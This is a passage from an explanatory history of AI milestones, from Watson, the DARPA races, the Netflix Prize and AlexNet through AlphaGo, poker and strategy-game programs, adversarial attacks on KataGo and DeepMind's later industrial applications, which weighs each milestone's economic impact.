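These customers were too few to sustain the business. By the end of 2020 IBM had dropped Watson for Oncology and a related product for genetics. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health division's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners, for just over $1 billion according to press reports. IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies for that division. The Watson name did better in more mundane work. In 2021, ten years after the match, IBM claimed 40,000 Watson customers, many of whom used it to answer routine customer enquiries. Lohr links that product to the language processing behind the quiz win.

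### Why treatment advice was harder than trivia

Every *Jeopardy!* clue has a known answer, so Watson's builders could test it on thousands of old clues and see exactly where it went wrong. In cancer care there is often no known answer to test against. STAT's reporters watched three Sloan Kettering specialists decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer that persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients, and there was no randomised trial to settle the choice between the alternatives. Watson was then trained on the doctors' preferences rather than on data about which patients had lived longer.

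The text was also different. An encyclopedia article states its main facts plainly. In a medical study, the detail that changes how doctors treat a patient may not be the main point, as Sloan Kettering's Mark Kris explained in an interview quoted by BigDATAwire (2021). In *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says that AI systems missed ambiguities and subtle clues in medical documents that a human doctor would notice. Hospitals also can't leave out scans, whereas IBM and the quiz's producers had agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that needed spoken instructions.

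Mistakes on the show did little harm. Watson's most famous error was answering Toronto when it had to name a US city. Its confidence was very low, but the rules of the final round require every player to answer, and it had bet only $947. If Watson were choosing medical treatments instead, and a bad treatment did 19 times as much harm as a good one did good, the formula for the buzzer would give a threshold of 19/20, or 95%, and Watson would have to stay silent far more often.

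Staying silent when unsure is also less useful in a clinic. The cheque reader of the 1990s could pass half its cheques to clerks and still pay for itself, because every easy cheque it read saved a clerk some typing. An oncologist spends little effort on easy cases and wants help with hard ones, where a system like Watson has the least to offer. At a hospital in Florida, STAT's reporters saw Watson recommend a chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen. The most favourable reports came from hospitals with too few specialists, because even the easy cases were hard for the staff there.

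### The DARPA races

DARPA, which had funded the DART logistics planner, began its races because the US military wanted vehicles that could drive without a soldier inside. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The vehicles in the races had to drive without remote control.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 15 | None finished, and the best covered about 7 miles |
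| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | Five finished, with Stanford University's Stanley first in just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | 60 miles in a mock town with other traffic | 11 | Six finished, with Carnegie Mellon University's Boss first in just over 4 hours |

Stanley shows how much the winners had to solve. Its lasers measured the ground accurately, but only for about 25 metres ahead, which was too short for fast driving. A camera could see much farther but could not measure height. Stanley's software therefore used the camera image to record the colours of ground that the lasers had just found to be flat, and treated similar colours farther away as drivable. It updated this colour model continuously, so it could cope when the road changed from grey gravel to brown dirt.

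The best result went from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months, but driverless taxis took much longer to arrive than that pace might have suggested, and the military missed its 2015 goal entirely. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started a car project in 2009. By the end of 2010 its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, with a person at the wheel as a precaution. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years. The project, by then a separate company called Waymo, first opened rides without a safety driver to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

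Most of those years were spent dealing with rare events. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 10,000 miles on average. It has a 99.4% chance of getting through a 60-mile race without a rescue, so it would be hard to tell from a perfect car in a single race. A fleet of such cars driving 500,000 miles a day would need about 50 rescues a day. The courses also left out much of what makes city driving difficult. The mock town of 2007 had stop signs, parked cars and professional drivers, but no pedestrians or traffic lights.

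Showing that a driverless car is safe takes even longer than making it safe. American drivers kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate *r* per mile, the probability that it would cover *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rn*). This falls below 5% only when *n* exceeds 3/*r*, or 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016 and found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can gather evidence about them sooner, and Waymo's published comparisons show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Engineers can use simulators to rehearse dangerous situations, but only those that somebody has thought of or that a car has already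 met.

A single accident could also end a programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not paying attention, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year.

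Waymo's cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas at the start of that month. Waymo does not disclose its fleet sizes, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates totaling at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that the company added that coverage across five areas within a week in October.

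Waymo may already be affecting human drivers. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data firm Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing alone does not show that Waymo is the cause. The service is still tiny relative to the national economy. If it provided four million rides a month, the figure raised as a question in Herger's title, at an assumed $20 each, it would bring in $960 million a year, about 0.003% of US GDP. Costs are a further obstacle, because Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

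The races were still a better guide to economic capability than Deep Blue's match had been. They tested a task that people pay for, trained many of the engineers who later worked on self-driving cars, and created demand for the spinning laser sensors that most of the 2007 finishers carried. They were a bad guide to timing because they measured how far a car could usually drive, while a taxi company needs to know how often it fails.

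### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-post service, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how customers would rate films. It published more than 100 million ratings that about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, as *Three levels of addressing the Netflix Prize* recounts. Entrants had to predict a few million further ratings with an error at least 10% lower than Cinematch's, the company's own system.

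The error measure was the root mean squared error, the square root of the average of (predicted rating − actual rating)². A program that is always one star off has an error of 1. Cinematch's error was about 0.95 stars, so the target was about 0.86, less than a tenth of a star lower. Netflix kept part of the test data secret, and *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains that the public leaderboard used a different part. This meant nobody could win by adjusting an entry until its leaderboard score rose. Teams had improved on Cinematch by more than 8.5% after 18 months, but the remaining 1.5 percentage points took another year and a half.

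Matrix factorisation, one of the most successful methods in the contest, uses the ratings to learn a short list of numbers for each film and each customer. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean, but one might turn out to describe how much action a film contains and how much a customer likes action. If a film has 0.9 for action and −0.2 for romance, and a customer has 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted rating is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.25 stars above average.

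The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, merged several rival groups and blended hundreds of models. It reached 10.06% in 2009. Another team reached the same score but submitted its entry 20 minutes later, so it got nothing.

Netflix never put the winning blend into its service. FlowingData's *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* quotes the company's explanation that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". Netflix's engineers had already taken two methods, one of them matrix factorisation, from an entry that won an interim prize in 2007. Together these had an error of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. The hundreds of further models in the final blend added only another two and a half points of improvement. Even the two simple methods needed reworking, because they were designed for 100 million fixed ratings and Netflix had billions, with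 more arriving every day.

Netflix's business had also changed. It launched streaming in 2007, and a customer who can start another film immediately needs an exact forecast less than one who waits days for a disc. The company could now see what people watched and when they gave up, which was more informative than their star ratings. Putting a few good films at the top of the screen also mattered more than accurately predicting that somebody would give a film two stars. The contest advanced research on recommendation, and its data became a standard test. But by the time somebody won, accuracy in predicting ratings was no longer a very good proxy for keeping customers happy.

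### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs labeled by people, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began publishing in 2009. Its yearly contest gave entrants 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per test image and failed only if none was right. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

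AlexNet, as people later called it, was a convolutional network like the one that had read cheques in the 1990s. The main difference was size. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights, compared with about 60,000 in LeCun's best-known digit reader. Krizhevsky trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards of the kind sold to video game players. For each batch of training images, the program compared the network's guesses with the correct labels, calculated how each weight had contributed to the error, and adjusted each weight slightly to reduce that error.

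Rival entries used visual features designed by experts, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture, and trained only a final classifier on them. Those features took years to refine and were useless for sound or text. AlexNet's features came from training, so a team with a different problem could apply the same procedure to its own data. Developers with only a few thousand images could even keep most of AlexNet's trained weights and retrain just the last layer for their own categories. IBM had hoped for this kind of transfer from Watson.

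Google hired the three researchers in 2013 by buying their small company. That May it introduced a search function that used a network of the same design to find users' own unlabelled photographs from words such as "sunset". Google said it had taken the research from an academic laboratory to a launched product in just over six months. The contest had tested almost exactly what the product did, attaching everyday words to ordinary photographs. Google already had the users, the photographs and the computers. A wrong picture in the search results usually did little harm, but in 2015 Google's photo service labelled two Black people as gorillas, and the company responded by blocking the label.

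Speech recognition had started moving to deep networks before AlexNet, although AlexNet often gets credit for that change too. Hinton's students and researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM had been replacing parts of speech recognisers with deep networks since about 2009, and Google was using one for voice search on Android phones in 2012, before the ImageNet result came out. Translation took longer because it needed a different kind of network, one that could turn a sentence of any length into another. Researchers published workable designs in 2014, and Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in late 2016. Image recognition, speech recognition and translation all used large networks, many examples and fast graphics chips. AlexNet's win made that approach famous and drew money and people to it, even where the details differed.

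The economic value of these products is hard to measure, because most of them were free improvements to services that people already used. One of the few good estimates is for a translation system that made no headlines. When eBay introduced its own machine translation in 2014, before neural translation was ready, exports through the site rose by about 11%, according to research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu. Deep learning's better-known success in image recognition encouraged Hinton to make a bolder forecast in 2016, that it would outdo radiologists within five years.

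### The four contests compared

The outcome of the Netflix Prize is hard to explain with the six features. The prize's output was already part of a paid service, its scoring was clear, its errors did little harm, and Netflix had millions of customers waiting. Netflix still did not adopt the winning blend, because a buyer compares a new system with the one already in place. AlexNet made 42% fewer errors than the runner-up, while adding hundreds of models to two simple methods in the Netflix blend improved its predictions by only a fortieth of a star. The features can show that a market exists, but not that the improvement is large enough to be worth installing.

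| | Watson | DARPA vehicles | Netflix Prize | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid output | Not trivia itself, though people are paid to look things up | Driving, but on a closed course | Part of a paid service | Very close to photo search |
| Given rules and scoring | Complete | Clear for the race, not for city streets | Complete | Complete |
| Cheap practice | Thousands of old clues | Slow and costly on real roads | 100 million ratings | 1.2 million labelled images |
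| Generality | Good for factual questions | Good for driving | Simple methods good, final blend poor | Very good |
| Cost of errors and checking | Low on television, high in a clinic | Very high on public roads | Low | Usually low |
| Running cost and delivery | 2,500 cores, and each hospital needed its own set-up | Expensive cars, introduced city by city | Too much engineering for the gain | Two graphics cards, and Google had the users |
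| Years to wide use | Never for cancer advice, about 10 for customer service | 13 to the first public driverless rides, 19 to 13 metropolitan areas | Never for the winning blend, under 5 for two simple methods | Under 1 for photo search, about 4 for translation |

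## Programs that learned by playing themselves, 2013 to 2019

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled. Moves in a game are hard to label that way, because a good move may not help until much later. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a system through trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as the score. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s, but attempts to repeat its success in other games were mostly disappointing. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers combined reinforcement learning with deep networks and far more computing power, and their programs beat top professionals at Go and at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Other researchers' programs beat poker professionals using a different kind of self-play.

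### Learning Atari games from the screen

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a DeepMind program that learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The program received only the screen image, the score and a list of possible joystick actions. A convolutional network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and estimated the points that would follow each action, a value called *Q*. The program usually took the action with the highest *Q*, but sometimes took a random one to explore options it had not tried.

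If an action earned a reward *r* and led to a new screen, training moved the old estimate towards

*r* + γ × (the highest *Q* on the new screen)

where γ, slightly below 1, makes distant points count for less. Suppose that shooting an alien earns 1 point, the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 10, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 10.9, so if the old estimate was 9, training raises it. As in TD-Gammon, each estimate learns from the next one. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and learning from them in order can make a network unstable, so the program stored its last million frames and trained on random samples from them.

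DeepMind's 2013 Atari program beat earlier methods at six of seven games and a human expert at three. By 2015 DeepMind had extended the work to 49 games, using the same network design and training settings for all of them. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that the program beat earlier learning methods at 43 of the games. In more than half of the 49, it reached over 75% of a professional games tester's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. At Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, it learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball bounced around behind the wall.

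The program scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards and fetch a key before earning any points. Random actions almost never get that far, so the program had no reward to learn from. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a later system succeeded across a set of 57 Atari games in 2020.

Kumaran and Hassabis hoped the technology would lead to more useful products, and gave the example of asking Google's app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. But unlike a video game, a trip has no on-screen score, and a planner can't repeat it thousands of times to find out which version goes best.

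### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and Go games last longer. Deep Blue's kind of search also depends on a good formula for scoring positions, and programmers had failed to write one for Go. DeepMind replaced the formula with neural networks, which it trained in three stages (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

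1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs. It picked the move that the human had played 57% of the time, while the best earlier program managed 44%. This took three weeks on 50 graphics cards.
2. A copy of this network played about 1.28 million games against its own earlier versions in one day. Training made the moves of the winning side more likely and those of the losing side less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
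3. A value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. Its training data came from 30 million self-play games, with one position from each. When the researchers used whole games instead, the network memorised the results, because positions from one game look so alike.

AlphaGo used these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising continuations instead of covering all of them to a fixed depth. At each position along a continuation, the program picks the move with the highest total of *Q* plus a bonus. *Q* is the average result of the simulations that included the move. The bonus is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. In the made-up example below, results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

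| Move | *Q* | *P* | *N* | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Move A has the better average, but the search has tried B only once, so the next simulation follows B until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. Suppose the value network rates this position at 0.40. AlphaGo also plays the game out quickly from there with a cruder policy. If it loses, that result counts as 0, and the program averages the two scores to get 0.20. B's average drops to 0.325 and its bonus to 0.10, so the next simulation goes back to A. After thousands of simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

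The search worked better with the first policy network, which imitated people, than with the stronger self-play copy. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this was because humans consider a wider range of good moves, while the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a formal match, using 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards. Fan won two of five faster informal games. Even on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and was rated about 960 points, or roughly four amateur ranks, above Crazy Stone, the best of them. Spreading the search over many machines added only 250 points, so most of the improvement came from the new method, although Crazy Stone ran without graphics cards. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player,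 3–0 in May 2017.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and never saw a human game. A single network produced both the move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of the result. For every position in a self-play game, the tree search also produced its own probabilities π, based on how often it had tried each move. Training then reduced

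(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where *z* is the actual result and the sum runs over the possible moves. The first term pulls the estimate towards the result, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gives a move 20% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the 20%. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

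After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It used 4 of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs), while the older version had used 48. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

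AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports these results, each from a 100-game match.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
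| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, while 5,000 TPUs generated games for it to learn from. Press reports emphasized the four hours, but a single TPU would have needed about five years to generate the games for the full nine-hour chess run. Chess programmers complained that the conditions of the match between the two programs handicapped Stockfish. In 2018, DeepMind held a 1,000-game rematch under fairer conditions, and AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

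By 2017 the general-purpose learning that Arthur Samuel had considered far from practical in 1959 was working, at least for board games.

### Poker

Unlike Go players, poker players can't see the whole state of the game, because their opponents' cards are hidden. A player who always bets with good cards and folds with bad ones reveals what they hold, so a strong program has to vary its actions at random in the right proportions. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, found those proportions using counterfactual regret minimisation. As it plays against itself, the program calculates how much better each possible action would have done than its current strategy, and adds the result to a running total called the action's regret. It then chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If calling has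 a regret of 30, raising 10 and folding −20, it calls 75% of the time, raises 25% and never folds.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Real poker is too large to calculate that strategy exactly, so Libratus solved a simplified version in advance and worked out finer details during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four specialists and won by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the game's compulsory bets) per 100 hands. The professionals met every evening to look for weaknesses in its play, and the program fixed some of its own weaknesses overnight. Libratus used millions of processor-hours on a supercomputer.

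Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm developed with Facebook in 2019, played at six-player tables, where the mathematical guarantee no longer holds. It still beat five professionals at a time over 10,000 hands, winning about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Computing its basic strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $150 in server rental. Neither program used deep learning. In both matches, every player started each hand with the same number of chips, which makes the game simpler than a tournament.

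Poker is unusual among these games because a winning program could earn money directly. But online poker sites ban such programs, and Pluribus's developers withheld its code partly to avoid harming online poker.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions per game. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. In training, they played 80% of their games against the network's current version and 20% against older versions. A reward given only for winning comes too rarely to guide so many decisions, so the developers also rewarded actions such as collecting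 resources.

Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for 24 hours). OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play. Whenever the game or the program changed, which happened more than twenty times, the team carried the trained network over to the new version instead of starting again. When the final version was ready, they trained a second network from scratch with a fifth of the computing, and it beat the first in over 98% of games. Much of the original computing had therefore gone into finding out what worked.

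In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 at Dota 2. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, so the professionals could not use their knowledge of the other 100. It also left out items that let a player control several units at once. Human programmers had written the rules for some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items, and the network received the state of the game as numbers, not as a picture.

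OpenAI then let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 3,140 of those wins came from opponents abandoning the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army in real time. Unlike AlphaZero, it began by imitating human games. It then trained in a league where some agents were trained to find weaknesses in others. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, known as TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. It played only one of the game's three races on a single map, and could read information from the whole visible map at once. A version that had to move its view around like a human lost to MaNa in January 2019. Later that year, a version without most of these restrictions reached grandmaster level, ranking above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server,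 but this was still short of beating the world champion.

### What people concluded in 2016 and 2017

In their paper on the Fan Hui match, Silver and colleagues described a win over a professional as something previously thought to be "at least a decade away", and news reports widely repeated the phrase. Of the three works they cite for it, two date from 2000 and 2002, when ten years or more was a correct forecast. The third is a 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed ten years but said he didn't like making predictions. Programs mastered Go about eight years earlier than he guessed. This was real evidence that specialists had underestimated deep networks, but weak evidence about how early machines would master anything else.

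Many people drew larger conclusions from AlphaGo. Two days after the Lee Sedol match ended, South Korea's government announced that it would invest a trillion won, about $860 million, in AI over five years. In April 2017 the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that AI would probably replace half of all jobs within ten years. He based this on more than Go. With only months of that period left, nothing on that scale has happened. In autumn 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that a fairly simple system could overtake centuries of human knowledge very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson replied that rapid progress at one narrow task is weak evidence of how fast a system could improve at the huge range of tasks that make up an economy.

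In May 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more useful analysis, listing properties of Go that had made AlphaGo possible. Nothing in the game is hidden or random, the moves are discrete, games are short, the result is clear, and a computer can simulate play perfectly and fast. A robot picking goods off a warehouse shelf has few of these advantages. His list covers two of the six features (given rules and plentiful practice) and explains why AI could succeed at Go long before succeeding at manual work that seems simpler.

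### Chollet's objection

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks when they should have been measuring intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Such a measure has to account for the system's initial knowledge, how much it practiced, and how far the test differs from the practice. These adjustments matter because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, and the resulting system may be unable to do anything else. Deep Blue's builders supplied mostly knowledge, while OpenAI Five's supplied mostly practice.

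These programs practised far more than humans do. DeepMind's Atari agent had about 38 days of play at each of the 49 games, whereas the professional tester had practised for about two hours. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for forty years would play 146,000 games, about 3% of what AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. A person who masters a new job in a week will probably learn the next one quickly too, but there is no reason to expect that of a system that needed millions of attempts.

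Chollet's definition has critics. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet also published a set of visual puzzles to measure this efficiency, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. People once mistook skill at chess for general intelligence in the same way. Even if Chollet's definition is wrong, though, a game win is not enough to infer wide ability.

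Chollet's objection also matters less for economic purposes because software that is inefficient to train can still be cheap to use. Developers need to train it only once. If training costs $10 million and 100,000 customers use the result, each has to cover only $100, and it doesn't matter to them that a person could have learned the task in a week. The objection matters most where practice is impossible, or where every customer needs something different and the cost can't be shared.

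AlphaZero used one algorithm for three games, and the Atari agent used one design for 49, a real advance on Deep Blue. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero's training in chess did not help it learn Go. Silver and colleagues also gave AlphaZero the complete rules, which it used to work out the consequences of every move it considered. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in November 2019, learned to predict those consequences itself, but it still needed unlimited practice at the real game.

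Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work for any continuous contest between two opposed teams "which can be simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances." Very few jobs fit that description. These programs shared a training method that could carry over only to problems that met the same conditions.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

Self-play also left a weakness that none of the famous matches exposed. KataGo is a freely available Go program, trained much like AlphaZero, that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged badly. Otherwise,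 the opponent played poorly enough to lose to amateurs. A human expert could learn the strategy and consistently beat KataGo without a computer's help. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy also works against several other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

KataGo is still as strong against ordinary opponents, but the discovery shows that a program can be superhuman on average and yet play worse than an amateur in the worst case, against the opponent that suits it least. A Go student using KataGo to analyse games needs only good average performance, but a bank that screens card payments also has to care about the worst case, because criminals look for fraud that the system misses and then repeat it.

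Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first, which KataGo's developer had used since late 2022, was to add examples of the troublesome positions to its training. This stopped the original attack, but the researchers trained new attackers that beat it. One won 56% of games against the strongest network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing, then won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. The third, replacing the convolutional network with a different design, did not remove the weakness either. Nobody appears to have published a defence since then that withstands newly trained attackers.

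Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself meets only the positions that players like itself produce, so even millions of games can leave out situations that a customer or a customer's adversary will create.

### AlphaGo and the six features

| Feature | AlphaGo |
|---|---|
| Paid output | Very little, since few people pay for Go lessons and analysis |
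| Given rules and scoring | Complete |
| Cheap practice | Over a million self-play games in a day |
| Generality | The program played only Go, but a simpler version of the method also learned chess and shogi |
| Cost of errors and checking | A lost game |
| Running cost and delivery | 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards against Fan Hui, and no product to deliver |

Most of these answers would also describe Deep Blue, and they suggest that AlphaGo itself would have almost no economic effect. The exception is generality, since by 2016 a method had already spread from Go to other work. Coulom and others had developed Monte Carlo tree search for Go programs ten years earlier, and Silver and colleagues point out that researchers had since used it in planning and scheduling, which companies pay for. AlphaGo's networks could plausibly spread in the same way, but only to work that takes little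 compute to simulate and can be scored clearly.

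## What the game-playing programs led to outside games, 2016 to 2026

In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis traced a long list of later work back to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol ten years earlier. The list includes predicted protein structures, mathematical proofs, faster algorithms and Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

Engineers can apply the method behind a game win to a problem outside games, or build one component of that method into a different kind of system. A win can also attract money and researchers to projects that are technically unrelated to the winning program.

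### Cooling data centres

Four months after the match, Google announced in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) that recommendations from a DeepMind system had cut the energy used for data centre cooling by 40% in a live test. The system used neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. Some networks predicted how efficiently a site would use electricity under different settings. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid unsafe recommendations.

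The saving was much smaller as a share of the whole electricity bill. Evans and Gao put the cut in overhead, the electricity that does not reach the computers, at 15%. Google's overhead at the time averaged about 12% of the computers' own consumption. A 15% cut would bring that down to 10.2% and lower the total bill by 1.6%.

The system went into regular use. DeepMind later reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres, with average energy savings of about 30%. DeepMind had limited the settings it could choose, and operators could switch it off at any time.

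AlphaGo may have contributed little to this. Google had started using machine learning on its cooling two years before the match, and the networks learned from records instead of self-play. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, declines to count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public source.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on the other side. It reports tests of a controller at a university and a commercial complex, and describes the controller's core algorithm as similar to Google's. At each step, the program generated 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded those likely to break a comfort or safety limit, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. AlphaGo's value network scored positions in a comparable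 way. But the cooling program did not search through sequences of later moves, and it had no simulator to train in. A month of operation produced only about 10,000 examples. The program cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

### Turning engineering problems into games

Video compression is a clearer case of a game-playing program doing a commercial job. An encoder has to choose how heavily to compress each frame of a video. Data used on one scene is not available for later ones, so the choices depend on each other, like moves in a game. A video has no opponent or winner, so DeepMind scored MuZero, its program that learns a game without being given the rules, against its own past results. MuZero got +1 if it beat its average on the same video and −1 if it did not. The comparison put staying under the size limit ahead of picture quality.

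In tests, the better of two versions of MuZero's video controller needed 6.28% less data than the standard encoder for the same measured quality, according to Rawat. *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (DeepMind, 2022) reports an average saving of 4% on the portion of YouTube's live traffic where Google introduced it. MuZero used tree search during training, but its developers then dropped the search for speed and used the network's first choice. One of them told Fortune (2022) that the project was "one tiny step into the real world". Self-driving cars and protein design were also under discussion as uses for MuZero, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules*, but the video controller is the only MuZero application among the confirmed deployments Rawat lists.

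DeepMind also turned two problems in computer science into single-player games for versions of AlphaZero. In one, AlphaDev builds a sorting program one processor instruction at a time and earns rewards when the program sorts test sequences correctly and quickly. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaDev's program for sorting three items used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program, and its program for five items used 42 instead of 46. For four items, AlphaDev only matched the human program.

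AlphaDev's sorting programs are now part of a standard C++ library that millions of developers use. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that they are up to 70% faster for short sequences but about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. Large sorts call the short ones many times, but also spend time on steps that AlphaDev did not change.

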